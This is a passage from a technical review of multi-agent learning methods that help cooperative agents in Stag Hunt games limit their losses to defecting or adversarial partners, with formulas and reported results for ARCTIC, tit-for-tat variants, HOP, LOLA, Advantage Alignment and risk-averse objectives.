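Roman and colleagues trained neural networks to play ARCTIC and entered them in the tournament with a starting capital of 0 or 1. The networks received the current capital as input. Each cell gives ARCTIC's score over 100 rounds, followed by its partner's.

| Partner | Starting capital 0 | Starting capital 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified learner | 94.31, 78.61 | 95.19, 81.92 |
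| Agent with cooperation-promoting beliefs | 93.52, 78.17 | 94.56, 82.03 |
| Own copy | 27.02, 27.02 | 73.36, 73.36 |
| Adversary | 24.85, 25.31 | 24.60, 25.82 |

ARCTIC lost very little to the adversary. It finished 0.15 points below the guaranteed 25 when it started with no capital and 0.40 below when it started with 1, while the unmodified learner finished 24.87 below. ARCTIC's shortfalls correspond to about 0.6 and 1.6 lone hunts per game. Under the exact budget rule, an agent with no capital would never have hunted alone here, so the 0.15 loss probably came from randomness left in the trained policy. With a capital of 1, the rule would have allowed four lone hunts.

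When ARCTIC played the unmodified learner, which almost always hunts stag, ARCTIC scored about 5 points less than the learner scores with its own copy, and the learner scored about 21 points less. These scores imply that ARCTIC took hare in about 22% of rounds, and that each time it lost 0.25 points and its partner lost a full point. Under the exact budget rule, the agent would have taken hare only in the first round and finished with 99.75 points, so most of the lost cooperation seems to come from the training and not from the rule. The unmodified learner kept hunting stag anyway, but a partner that retaliates might not.

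ARCTIC did worst when paired with a copy of itself. Two agents that start without capital both take hare and earn the maximin value, so neither gains capital or has a reason to change. Their average of 27.02 means they hunted together in fewer than three rounds out of 100. When Roman and colleagues simulated ARCTIC without neural networks, two copies did learn to hunt stag together, probably because those simulations included 5% random action noise. If one agent hunts stag by accident while its partner takes hare, the partner gains 0.5 in capital, enough for two lone hunts.

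Starting with a capital of 1 raised the score with a copy to 73.36 and lowered the score against the adversary by only 0.25. The same change in the Prisoner's Dilemma raised the score with a copy from 34.12 to 45.35 and lowered the score against the adversary by 0.18. In the Stag Hunt, however, two copies that each have enough capital for four lone hunts should hunt stag from the beginning, and the scores imply that they hunted it together in only about 57 to 64 rounds. By Powers and Shoham's standard, both versions of ARCTIC are very nearly safe, but neither is compatible.

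### When hare pays a constant amount

ARCTIC can start with no capital on Roman and colleagues' matrix only because T is greater than P. If T equals P, taking hare never adds to the agent's capital, so an agent that starts with none never hunts stag. This matches the growth formula, where d = T − P = 0 makes C equal to 0 and the growth factor equal to 1. T equals P in Melting Pot's Stag Hunt (payoffs 4, 0, 2 and 2), so an ARCTIC agent that started there without capital would never cooperate with anyone.

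A starting capital helps less in these games. If the agent hunts stag with probability α and its partner with probability q, the agent's capital changes on average by

α[q(R − P) − (1 − q)(P − S)].

For Ganguly and colleagues' payoffs (5, −5, 2 and 2), this is α[3q − 7(1 − q)], which is positive only if q is above the threshold belief of 0.7. The agent's capital therefore grows on average only with partners that already hunt stag often enough to make hunting stag worthwhile. For two copies of the agent to gain capital on average, each would have to start by hunting stag more than 70% of the time, which requires a capital of more than 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 points, or about half of the payoff range. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, by contrast, two copies gain capital on average from any positive starting point.

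When hare yields a constant amount, it is probably more useful to treat the starting capital as a fixed number of trial hunts. Each failed trial loses P − S, which is 7 points with Ganguly and colleagues' payoffs, and each successful joint hunt wins back 3. Two trials would limit the expected loss to 14 points, but the agent would permanently stop cooperating with a partner that failed to hunt stag by mistake in both.

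### Limits and later work

Roman and colleagues note that their method, ARCTIC, requires the maximin value and a clear notion of cooperation, both of which are harder to obtain in larger environments. They add that it can end up with an unfair share of the rewards, because it accepts anything above the maximin value.

The earlier paper *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) handles unknown payoffs in matrix games by estimating both players' maximin values from the rewards observed during play. Two copies of the algorithm then aim for the egalitarian solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains above their maximin values. In a Stag Hunt, that solution is joint stag hunting. The loss from learning over n rounds grows roughly in proportion to n^(2/3), so it is about a hundred times larger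 in a game a thousand times longer. Tossou and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better. Their agent has to see both players' rewards and know in advance whether its partner is a copy, but whether a partner will cooperate is the main thing a stag hunter among strangers needs to find out.

Games such as no-limit poker are too large for a designer to compute their exact value. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) replaces that value with the worst payoff the agent's own strategy could receive. The paper concerns zero-sum games, but the budget argument allows the same replacement in a Stag Hunt. If a policy of gathering plants on a grid earns at least 20 points whatever the partner does, the designer can use 20 in place of the maximin value. The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of 20, which ought to come from tests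 against an adversary.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a looser standard, adaptation safety, which requires that adapting to an opponent not make the agent more exploitable. This standard makes sense if the agent's original strategy is nearly safe. It would be too weak for a cooperative learner in a Stag Hunt, because an agent that always hunts stag is already maximally exploitable, so any adaptation would pass.

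Larger environments also make cooperation harder to define. For their neural networks, Roman and colleagues suggest that a partner can tell whether the agent is cooperating by checking if its own rewards reach the value of the game. In practice, they count rewards above that value. This works on their matrix, where a partner earns more than 0.25 only if the agent hunts stag. If the reward for hare doesn't depend on what the agent does, this measure would miss the agent's attempts to cooperate with a partner that hunts hare.

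A partner can also hold a budgeting agent to exactly its maximin value while earning more itself. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, suppose the partner hunts stag for one round while the agent takes hare, then takes hare for two rounds while the agent spends its winnings on lone stag hunts. If they repeat this cycle, the agent remains safe throughout but averages 0.25 per round, while its partner averages 0.5. A self-interested partner would do better by always hunting stag, which earns it 1 per round, so this is mainly a risk with partners that want to finish ahead.

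In other games, a self-interested partner may benefit from exploiting a safe agent. Powers and colleagues give the example of Chicken, in which each player prefers to dare while the other yields, but both do badly if both dare. A partner that knows the agent will secure its maximin value can dare every time and get the higher payoff.

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) addresses this problem with an algorithm called LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly). LAFF works through a list of strategies, moving to the next when its average reward falls short of a target. Some learn a best response to the partner, others propose an outcome and punish the partner for departing from it, and the last is the maximin strategy. If learning a best response earns LAFF less than a fair share, it switches to enforcing the egalitarian solution. DiGiovanni and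 Tewari prove that, when such a solution is enforceable, a partner with limited memory cannot profit in the long run from holding LAFF below its fair share. In return, they give up the maximin guarantee against partners that would earn more than the fair outcome gives them when LAFF plays its maximin strategy.

LAFF was tested against seven other algorithms in 11 games of 200,000 rounds each. When each algorithm faced the partner that did best against it, LAFF scored second highest, behind Bully, which insists on its preferred outcome. None of the other algorithms did better against LAFF than LAFF did, so a designer whose agent would face LAFF had no reason to choose another algorithm from the group.

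LAFF is less suitable for a Stag Hunt with a hare player. It punishes only for as long as it takes to make deviating unprofitable, and in a Stag Hunt the partner already loses R − T by deviating. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, the formula gives a punishment of zero rounds if the designer asks for an extra margin of at most 0.25. LAFF therefore keeps hunting stag alone when it tries to enforce the fair outcome, and it does this at several points on its list before it reaches the maximin strategy. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that punishment is strategically necessary only when the partner benefits from its behaviour, which a hare player does not. LAFF's average eventually approaches the maximin value, but the bound on its total loss grows roughly in proportion to n^(2/3), where n is the length of the game. Under the exact budget rule, the expected total loss never exceeds the starting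 capital.

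## Recognising a defecting partner and responding

A budgeting agent limits its losses without working out what kind of partner it has. An agent can also watch what its partner does and stop hunting stag once the partner starts taking hare. In a matrix game, where each player sees the other's action after every round, very simple rules do this well. Recognising and responding to defection is harder in games where a hunt takes many moves, and when partners make mistakes.

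### Tit-for-tat and grim trigger

The figures for these rules are calculated from the payoffs, not measured in experiments. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, tit-for-tat, which copies its partner's last action, earns 100 points over 100 rounds when paired with a copy of itself. Against a partner that always hunts hare, it falls short of the 25 points guaranteed by hunting hare every round only by the loss from hunting stag alone in the first round.

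No other opponent can do more damage on this matrix. A tit-for-tat player hunts alone only when its partner switches from stag to hare, or opens with hare. To cause a second lone hunt, the partner must first switch back to stag, and in that round the tit-for-tat player is still taking hare and earns T. Each lone hunt after the first therefore comes with a round that earns T, and all the other rounds earn R or P. Compared with the guarantee of P per round, a lone hunt loses P − S and a round at T gains T − P. The player's total can fall no more than one lone-hunter loss below the guarantee if

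T − P ≥ P − S.

The condition holds for Roman and colleagues' matrix, where the two sides are 0.5 and 0.25. It holds with equality when the payoffs R, S, T and P are 4, 1, 3 and 2, since both sides are 1. It fails when they are 5, 0, 3 and 2, and in every game where hunting hare gives the same payoff whatever the partner does.

Where the condition fails, a partner that alternates between hare and stag lowers the player's payoff by (P − S) − (T − P) every two rounds. The loss is 7 points with Ganguly and colleagues' payoffs (R = 5, S = −5, T = 2, P = 2) and 9 points on the matrix with S at −10. Only an adversary would do this, since with the first payoffs it averages −1.5 per round when it could earn 5 by hunting stag.

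Grim trigger takes hare permanently after the partner's first defection. It therefore hunts alone at most once, so its total loss is at most P − S in any Stag Hunt where T is at least P. But a single mistake by the partner also ends cooperation permanently. A forgiving version of tit-for-tat instead hunts stag with some probability, here one in ten, after its partner takes hare.

The table gives expected totals for the three rules over 100 rounds on Roman and colleagues' matrix.

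| Partner | Tit-for-tat | Forgiving tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own copy, no mistakes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Own copy, each player's action flips in 1% of rounds | 69 | 91 | 57 |
| Takes hare at random in 20% of rounds | 77 | 77 | 66 |
| Alternates, starting with hare | 37.5 | 38.8 | 49.8 |
| Hare player | 24.75 | 22.3 | 24.75 |

Mistakes do the most harm when both players follow the same strict rule. After one slip, two tit-for-tat players take turns hunting stag alone and average 0.375 per round until another slip breaks the pattern. In a long enough game, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes and average 0.5, however rare the slips are. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* traces this finding to Per Molander's 1985 work, which showed that tit-for-tat breaks down at arbitrarily small error rates. With the same 1% of slips, two players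 that always hunt stag would earn about 99 points each. Forgiving one defection in ten recovers most of the difference but loses about 2.5 more points against a hare player.

Rules like these also make it worth opening with stag when the learner has little reason to trust its partner. Suppose the partner either hunts stag in every round or takes hare in every round, and the game lasts n rounds. Compared with always taking hare, a player that opens with stag and then responds gains n(R − T) with the first partner and loses P − S with the second. Opening with stag is the better choice if the probability of having the first kind of partner is above

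(P − S) / [(P − S) + n(R − T)].

An agent that responds to defection needs less confidence that its partner will cooperate when the game has more rounds. On the matrix with S at −10, the required probability falls from 92% for one round, which is the ordinary threshold belief, to 52% for ten rounds and 10% for a hundred. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, 1% is enough for a hundred rounds. Such an agent can therefore try cooperating with strangers in games where an agent that does not respond should take hare.

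### Tit-for-tat for games with many moves

In a grid game no single move is "stag" or "hare". A step to the left might begin a joint hunt, lead towards a plant, or make no difference. To apply tit-for-tat to such games, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, judge each of the partner's moves by how much reward it brings the partner. Their agent works as follows:

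1. Before deployment, the designer trains two policies in self-play. For the cooperative policy, each agent receives the sum of both players' rewards. For the safe policy, each agent receives only its own.
2. The agent starts the game with the cooperative policy.
3. When the partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times, half of them with the actual move and half with the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average reward is the partner's debit for that step.
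4. The agent adds up the debits. If the total passes a threshold, it plays the safe policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation with the debit reset to zero.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in two games with the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Coins, two players collect coloured coins on a 5 × 5 grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. In a version of Atari Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran 1,000 games for each pairing. The table shows the results for Coins. The exposure column gives the agent's score against a defector minus a defector's score against another defector.

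| Agent | Score with own copy | Exposure to a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Deep tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger based on moves | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Deep tit-for-tat kept most of the benefit of cooperation and avoided nearly three quarters of the unconditional cooperator's loss. In Pong its exposure was −1, compared with −18 for the unconditional cooperator. The grim-trigger agent switched permanently to the safe policy as soon as its partner's move differed from the one its own cooperative policy would have chosen. Such differences are common in a grid game and often harmless, so the agent behaved almost exactly like a defector, even with its own copy. Deep tit-for-tat ignores harmless differences because it records no debit when two moves lead to the same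 rewards.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also froze the agent in Coins and trained a selfish learner against it. The learner came to cooperate, whereas learners trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to take its coins.

They did not test a Stag Hunt, and their method would need changes to protect a stag hunter. Their definition of a social dilemma requires that a player can gain by defecting against a cooperator. In a Stag Hunt, the partner loses R − T by taking hare, so the partner's debit is negative. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, a hare player would accumulate 0.25 in credit per round while the agent kept hunting stag alone. The safe policy is also a problem, because selfish self-play on this matrix produces another stag hunter, as it did in Roman and colleagues' tournament.

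Both problems look fixable. The agent could count its own loss from the partner's move, which is R − S when the partner takes hare, and the designer could train the safe policy against a hare player. The agent would still return to stag after every punishment and lose P − S each time. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making punishments harsher with each repetition. If punishments started at one round and doubled in length each time, an agent facing a hare player would hunt stag alone seven times in 100 rounds. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, it would lose 1.75 of the guaranteed 25 points. Nobody appears to have tested such a version.

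### Inferring what the partner is hunting

An agent can respond sooner if it predicts that its partner is going for hare before the partner catches one. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces HOP, an agent built to make this prediction, and tests it in a Stag Hunt with partners that always hunt hare.

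Four agents move around a grid for at most 30 steps. Catching a stag requires at least two agents to hunt together on its square, and they share its 10 points equally. A hare is worth 1 point, and one agent can catch it alone. Hunters leave the game after a catch. There are four hares and one stag in one setting, and four hares and two stags in another, which ends five steps after the first catch. An agent that hunts a stag alone loses no points, but misses the hare it could have caught.

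HOP keeps a belief about whether each other agent is hunting stag or hare. Within an episode, it updates this belief by comparing the agent's moves with those that a neural network trained on past play predicts for a stag hunter and for a hare hunter. An agent that keeps walking towards a hare soon looks like a hare hunter. HOP starts the next episode with a belief that combines its earlier belief with what the agent hunted last time. To choose an action, HOP draws a set of goals for the other agents from its beliefs and searches ahead for its own best moves given those goals. It does this eight times and averages the results.

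Huang and colleagues first trained each method in self-play, then placed one agent with three partners of another kind for 2,400 steps and measured its reward over the last 600. The agents could keep learning throughout. The reward was scaled so that 1 is the reward of an agent trained at length against those partners and 0 is the worst result among the methods tested and random play. Each score is the average of ten runs.

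| Agent | One stag: with hare hunters | One stag: with stag hunters | Two stags: with hare hunters | Two stags: with stag hunters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOP | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| HOP without goals | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| LOLA | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| A3C, selfish | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| A3C, prosocial | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

Selfish A3C scored 1.00 with hare hunters in the one-stag setting because it had mainly learned to hunt hare in self-play and did not need to adapt. In the two-stag setting it had learned to hunt stag, and it scored only 0.25 with hare hunters. HOP did best among the agents that had learned to hunt stag, but it still lost half to two thirds of the available improvement. The prosocial agent again did worst. It also did badly with stag hunters in the two-stag setting, so hunting stag without a partner does not explain all of its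 poor results.

Mistaken beliefs about its partners probably do not explain HOP's remaining losses. During the test, each episode in which a partner hunted hare reduced HOP's starting belief in a stag hunt by 5% of its current value. Measurement began after at least 60 episodes, when less than 5% of the original belief should have remained. The losses may instead come from self-play, where the networks that guide HOP's search learned which moves are promising and how much each position is worth.

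Removing parts of HOP gives similar evidence. In the two-stag setting, removing the updates between episodes lowered its score with hare hunters from 0.36 to 0.31, and removing the updates within an episode lowered it to 0.34. Removing the updates within an episode had a larger effect with partners that moved at random, cutting the score from 0.78 to 0.65.

An agent does not need an accurate model of its partner, as long as the errors do not change which action it judges best. Huang and colleagues derive how large an error HOP can tolerate in two-player matrix games. For a Stag Hunt, their condition requires the estimated probability that the partner hunts stag to fall on the same side of the threshold belief as the true probability. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, an agent whose partner hunts stag 10% of the time can overestimate this by almost 40 percentage points and still correctly take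 hare. On the matrix with S at −10, an agent whose partner hunts stag 95% of the time can underestimate this by only about 3 percentage points before it wrongly takes hare.

### Telling mistakes from intentions

*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* deals with partners whose actions sometimes differ from what they intended. It compares two agents that plan ahead and favour actions that reveal more about the partner. One agent assumes the partner intended each action, while the other treats each action as noisy evidence of a hidden intention.

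Suppose each action flips with probability ε, and before the round the agent believed with probability p that its partner would intend to cooperate. After seeing a defection, the probability that the partner meant to cooperate is

εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)].

This is above one half only if p is greater than 1 − ε. With ε at 0.05 and p at 0.954, a value the agents learned in the experiments, the result is 0.52 and the agent leans slightly towards forgiving. With ε at 0.15, the agents learned a p of only 0.761, which gives 0.36. The agents looked several rounds ahead and could weigh a run of actions, so they did not have to judge a partner on one defection.

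Most experiments use a Prisoner's Dilemma of 5,000 rounds, repeated with 30 random seeds. Inferring intentions helped against tit-for-tat partners at nearly every error rate. When paired with a copy of itself, the agent cooperated in 80% of rounds when 5% of actions flipped, 60% when 10% flipped, and only 25% when 15% flipped. Accurate inference caused this collapse. A run of errors led one agent to conclude that its partner was hostile and to start defecting on purpose. The other agent correctly recognised this and retaliated, and both then learned to expect defection.

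Two details of the set-up affect how much a designer can conclude. The agent that inferred intentions had the true error rate, while the other had no information about it. The results also depended heavily on how often the agents revised their model of the partner. In shorter tuning runs at an error rate of 10%, copies of the intention-inferring agent cooperated in 74% of rounds when they revised the model every 50 rounds, but in only 17% when they revised it every 5. Frequent revision made them overreact to chance runs of errors.

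In the Stag Hunt, with payoffs of 4, 1, 3 and 2, the advantage of inferring intentions largely disappeared. The two agents scored about the same when paired with copies of themselves and with a partner that repeats its action after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. The simpler agent did slightly better against tit-for-tat at low error rates. Neither agent's cooperation collapsed suddenly as errors increased. The paper attributes this to the lack of any temptation to defect in this game, which makes the reason for a defection matter less.

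That explanation may hold only for mild payoffs. On the matrix the paper uses, an agent loses 1 point per round by wrongly giving up on a partner that hunts stag or by wrongly trusting one that takes hare. On the matrix with S at −10, wrongly giving up still loses 1 point but wrongly trusting loses 11, so it matters much more whether a run of defections is accidental. In the experiments, two ways of representing the partner worked about equally well with partners that reciprocate. No partner always took hare, so the results don't measure how many points the agents would lose to one that did.

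### Learning to respond from varied partners

An agent can also learn how to respond by training with partners that behave differently. In Tang and colleagues' method, the agent plays each episode with a partner drawn at random from a varied set. The agent's policy has a memory but receives no label for the partner, so the agent can only tell partners apart by how they play. The part of the network that estimates future rewards receives the label during training, which makes learning much more stable. The set needs only one partner from each equilibrium, in this case a stag hunter and a hare taker. The method cannot work in a single-round game, because the agent has no moves to observe before choosing.

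Against a hare player, the agent trained with varied partners still hunted alone in an average of 3.6 rounds out of 10, whereas tit-for-tat would have done so once. Training with varied partners is therefore less reliable than a one-line rule like tit-for-tat, but it also applies to games where nobody can write such a rule.

Liu and Fang (2023), in *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, tried to get the same result without a prepared set of partners. Their agents learn to hunt stag because they receive a bonus for risky actions with high possible returns. During training, each agent also learns to predict the other's actions, using the same features it uses to choose its own. The other agent explores and changes its strategy as it learns, so the predictions cover more than its final behaviour. After deployment, the agent no longer receives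 rewards, but it keeps training its predictions on what the new partner does. This changes the shared features and therefore the agent's own choices.

In testing, the agent played a ten-round Stag Hunt with payoffs of 2, −10, 1 and 1, as well as a Prisoner's Dilemma and two grid games. The cooperative partners were trained with the same method as the agent. The defecting partners were trained with a standard method and had not learned to cooperate. The scores are averages over 100 games.

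| Game | With a cooperator | With a defector, prediction task included | With a defector, no prediction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, ten rounds | 20 | 0.65 | −100 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, ten rounds | 20 | −1.08 | −5 |
| Monster-Hunt | 21.4 | −12.1 | −15.0 |
| Escalation | 11.3 | 0.18 | −0.55 |

In the Stag Hunt, the agent without the prediction task hunted alone in all ten rounds, while the agent with it switched to hare almost as fast as possible. The latter averaged 0.65 points, slightly more than the −1 (−10 + 9) that an agent gets by hunting alone once and then taking hare, perhaps because the partner occasionally hunted stag. Always taking hare would have earned 10 points, so the agent fell 9.35 points short of its maximin value, although Liu and Fang conclude that it avoids exploitation and secures a guaranteed reward. One lone hunt loses 11 points relative to hare, which is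 more than ten rounds of joint hunting can gain over ten rounds of hare. In a game this short, even an agent that responds perfectly should open with stag only if it is at least 52% sure that its partner will hunt stag.

The response was much weaker in Monster-Hunt, where the prediction task improved the score with a defector by only 3 points. In the matrix games the agent sees its partner's last action directly, whereas on the grid it has to recognise defection from movement. Part of the loss may also be unavoidable. An agent that meets the monster alone loses 10 points, and it may not always be able to avoid this because the monster moves towards the nearest agent.

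*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, by Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), applies training of this kind to language models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, models from several families became greedy in all three of its games, although they had started out more cooperative in the simplest one. The remedy is Advantage Alignment, a method that changes how much each action counts in the learning update. An action's advantage for a player is how much better it turns out than that player's average. The update weights the action in round t by

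A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier rounds k.

A₁ is the learner's advantage, A₂ is its partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ discounts rounds that are further apart. If earlier rounds went well for the learner, the sum is positive and the learner favours actions that help its partner. If they went badly, the sum is negative and it favours actions that hurt its partner. Over many games, this teaches the model to reciprocate. In half of the training games, the partner was an earlier version of the same model, which kept the partners varied.

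The trained models learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and against a partner that always defected they lost only the first round. In a game where two players divide items they value differently, the models reached about 86% of the full benefit of cooperation and behaved more like grim trigger: one defection often ended cooperation for good. In the third game the players could also send each other messages, and the models cooperated with cooperators while almost always defecting against defectors. Piche and colleagues then froze a trained model in this game and trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it. The opponent learned to cooperate, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's learner had done in Coins.

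None of the three games is a Stag Hunt, and neither the training nor the final test carries over to one directly. If a model already tends to hunt stag, its earlier versions would too, so its training partners might never take hare. If hare gives a constant reward, a hare player earns the same whatever the learner does, so the partner's advantage is zero and the added term drops out. The learner would still learn in the ordinary way that taking hare earns more than hunting stag alone, but only if it met hare players in training. The final test would be uninformative because an opponent that maximises its own reward against any stag hunter learns to hunt stag. To repeat the experiment in a Stag Hunt, a designer would need to add hare players to the training partners and reward the test opponent for lowering the model's score.

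### Influencing a partner that learns

Advantage Alignment is an opponent-shaping method, in which the learner accounts for how its actions will change what its partner learns. The first such method was LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). As Qiao and colleagues describe it, a LOLA learner assumes that its partner will take one gradient step to improve the partner's own reward. It then updates its own policy to do well against the updated partner.

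In a one-round Stag Hunt, it is possible to work out what this changes. Let p be the learner's probability of hunting stag, q the partner's, and α the partner's assumed learning rate. An ordinary learner moves towards stag when q is above the threshold belief q*. Every increase in p gives the partner more reason to hunt stag, and the learner benefits when it does. If both policies are simple probabilities, a LOLA learner moves towards stag when

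q > q* − α[p(R − S) + (1 − p)(T − P)].

The term in brackets is the learner's gain when its partner hunts stag instead of taking hare. It is never negative if T is at least P, so LOLA lowers the threshold. On Roman and colleagues' matrix, with p at 0.5 and α at 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.425. On the matrix with S at −10, a rate of 0.01 lowers the threshold from 0.92 to 0.84, and two learners that start at 0.5 still end up taking hare. This fits Qiao and colleagues' results, where LOLA was one of the three established methods that settled near the hare payoff on that matrix.

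The benefit of hunting stag to influence a defecting partner depends entirely on whether and how the partner learns. A partner with a fixed policy of hunting hare takes no gradient steps, so trying to influence it only adds to the cooperative agent's loss. An adversary that learns updates towards whatever lowers the cooperative agent's payoff, which in a Stag Hunt means hunting hare.

LOLA can even keep a learner hunting stag alone. If the learner's policy is a simple probability and it already hunts stag in every round, it will keep doing so against a hare player whenever α(R − S) is greater than q*. This requires α to be above 0.5 on Roman and colleagues' matrix, but only above about 0.065 on the matrix with S at −10. Most implementations instead get the probability by passing a parameter through a function that flattens out near 0 and 1. The expected influence on a partner that nearly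 always takes hare is then almost zero, so the learner behaves like an ordinary one.

In Huang and colleagues' tests, LOLA scored 0.41 and 0.28 with hare hunters in the two settings, worse than HOP in both. Piche and colleagues write that the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models and is one reason they chose Advantage Alignment.

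In preference-based opponent shaping, Qiao and colleagues' method, the learner learns how much weight to give its partner's losses. A positive weight makes it more cooperative, and a negative one makes it more hostile. The learner continually estimates how much the partner's weight changes when its own does, and uses this to judge whether raising its own weight will lead the partner to do the same. To do this, it needs access to the partner's rewards, gradients and learning rule, which a designer can arrange in a simulation but not with a stranger.

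The estimate also has a weakness with partners whose policies are frozen. When the two weights have barely changed recently, the algorithm assumes that the partner fully reciprocates goodwill. A frozen partner's weight never changes, so the algorithm would always make this assumption about it, whether it hunts stag or takes hare. Qiao and colleagues did not test the learner with a frozen hare player. The learner did settle on hare when paired with other kinds of learners, but those partners were also adjusting their policies.

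## Making the learner averse to risk

With risk budgets and response rules, the agent still tries to earn the highest average payoff. A designer can instead change the agent's goal so that it values an uncertain payoff at less than its average. Hunting stag is the more uncertain choice in a Stag Hunt, so a risk-averse agent needs more confidence in its partner before it hunts. This makes the agent safer, but mainly because it hunts stag less often.

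### How risk aversion raises the threshold

A common risk-averse objective is entropic risk, which Mohammadi and colleagues also use. With risk aversion written as a positive number a, in place of their negative β, it values an uncertain payoff X at

−(1/a) log E[exp(−aX)].

As a approaches zero, the value approaches the average payoff, and as a grows, it approaches the worst possible payoff. A guaranteed payoff keeps its full value at any a.

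Suppose stag pays 4 if the partner joins and 0 otherwise, and hare always pays 2. If the partner hunts stag with probability q and a is 1, stag is worth −log(q·e⁻⁴ + 1 − q). This equals 2, the value of hare, when

q = (1 − e⁻²) / (1 − e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.88.

A risk-neutral agent would hunt stag whenever the probability q that its partner does so is above 0.5. With a partner that hunts stag 80% of the time, hunting stag earns 3.2 points per round on average, but the risk-averse agent takes hare and gives up 1.2 points per round.

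Mohammadi and colleagues derive the threshold for any payoffs. In this notation it is

(e^(−aS) − e^(−aP)) / [(e^(−aS) − e^(−aP)) + (e^(−aT) − e^(−aR))].

| Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | Risk-neutral | a = 0.1 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 4, 0, 2, 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 5, −5, 2, 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| 4, −10, 3, 1 | 0.92 | 0.96 | above 0.99999 |

The same value of a has very different effects in these games, partly because its effect depends on the payoff units. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on the threshold as doubling a. A designer who copies a value of a from one game to another without rescaling it may get an agent that never hunts or one that is hardly cautious.

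*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* explains entropic risk as a contest with an imaginary adversary. The adversary changes the partner's probabilities to hurt the agent, but incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. In the game with payoffs of 4, 0, 2 and 2, the adversary lowers the partner's probability of hunting stag from the threshold of 0.88 to 0.12. Stag then earns 0.48 on average, and the penalty adds 1.52, for a total of 2, the same as hare.

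The penalty is infinite for any action the partner never takes, so the imaginary adversary cannot introduce hare if the agent trains with a partner that always hunts stag. Stag then keeps its full value of 4 however risk-averse the agent is. Exploration by the partner changes this only if it is frequent enough. A partner that hunts stag in 95% of rounds and takes hare in the rest is still above the threshold of 0.88, so the agent learns to hunt. If the designer then freezes the agent's policy, the agent loses 2 points per round to a hare player, as a risk-neutral hunter would. If a is above about 1.5, the threshold passes 0.95 and the agent takes hare even with this partner. In a one-round game, risk aversion can therefore turn a stag hunter into a hare player, but it does not produce a policy that hunts with some partners and takes hare with others.

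Risk aversion gives some protection to an agent that keeps learning. Suppose the agent's belief that its partner will hunt starts at 0.95 and moves a tenth of the way towards each action it sees. Against a partner that always takes hare, a risk-neutral agent hunts alone seven times before its belief falls below 0.5. The risk-averse agent, with a threshold of 0.88, hunts alone only once, which saves it 12 points. But it also reacts to accidents. If a partner that normally hunts takes hare once by mistake, the risk-averse agent takes hare for the next two rounds and loses 4 points.

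In the large populations that Mohammadi and colleagues study, each Stag Hunt has a single degree of risk aversion at which the long-run outcome switches from stag to hare. On a balanced matrix such as Roman and colleagues', this threshold is exactly zero, so any risk aversion favours hare, provided the population is large enough, and any taste for risk favours stag.

### Where caution leads to cooperation

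Risk aversion can encourage cooperation in some games. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* gives an example in which two players each receive 1 if at least one of them contributes, and contributing costs 0.4. A contributor always earns 0.6, while a player that does nothing earns 1 or 0 depending on its partner, so doing nothing is the riskier choice. A risk-neutral player contributes if its partner does so less than 60% of the time. For a risk-averse player with *a* = 1, that threshold rises to 71%.

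The paper proves that enough risk aversion rules out equilibria in which one player bears much more of the burden than the other. It also uses the imaginary adversary in training. Each agent practises against an adversary that loses reward for straying too far from the real partner's behaviour. In a cooking game where each movement slightly reduced the agent's reward, ordinary learners always ended up with one cook standing idle. Agents trained with the limited adversary shared the work and scored higher. The method also helped pairs of language models solve maths problems by debate. In the pairing that gained most, both models reached the right answer on 85% of problems, compared with 71% after ordinary training.

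A stag hunter is in the opposite position from these contributors, because its effort is worth nothing unless its partner joins. The same training would therefore tend to push it towards hare. An agent with memory might learn something better, since the adversary would sometimes take hare during training, which ordinary self-play partners seldom do. The experiments did not include a Stag Hunt, so these predictions are guesses.

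### Risk-averse agents on a grid

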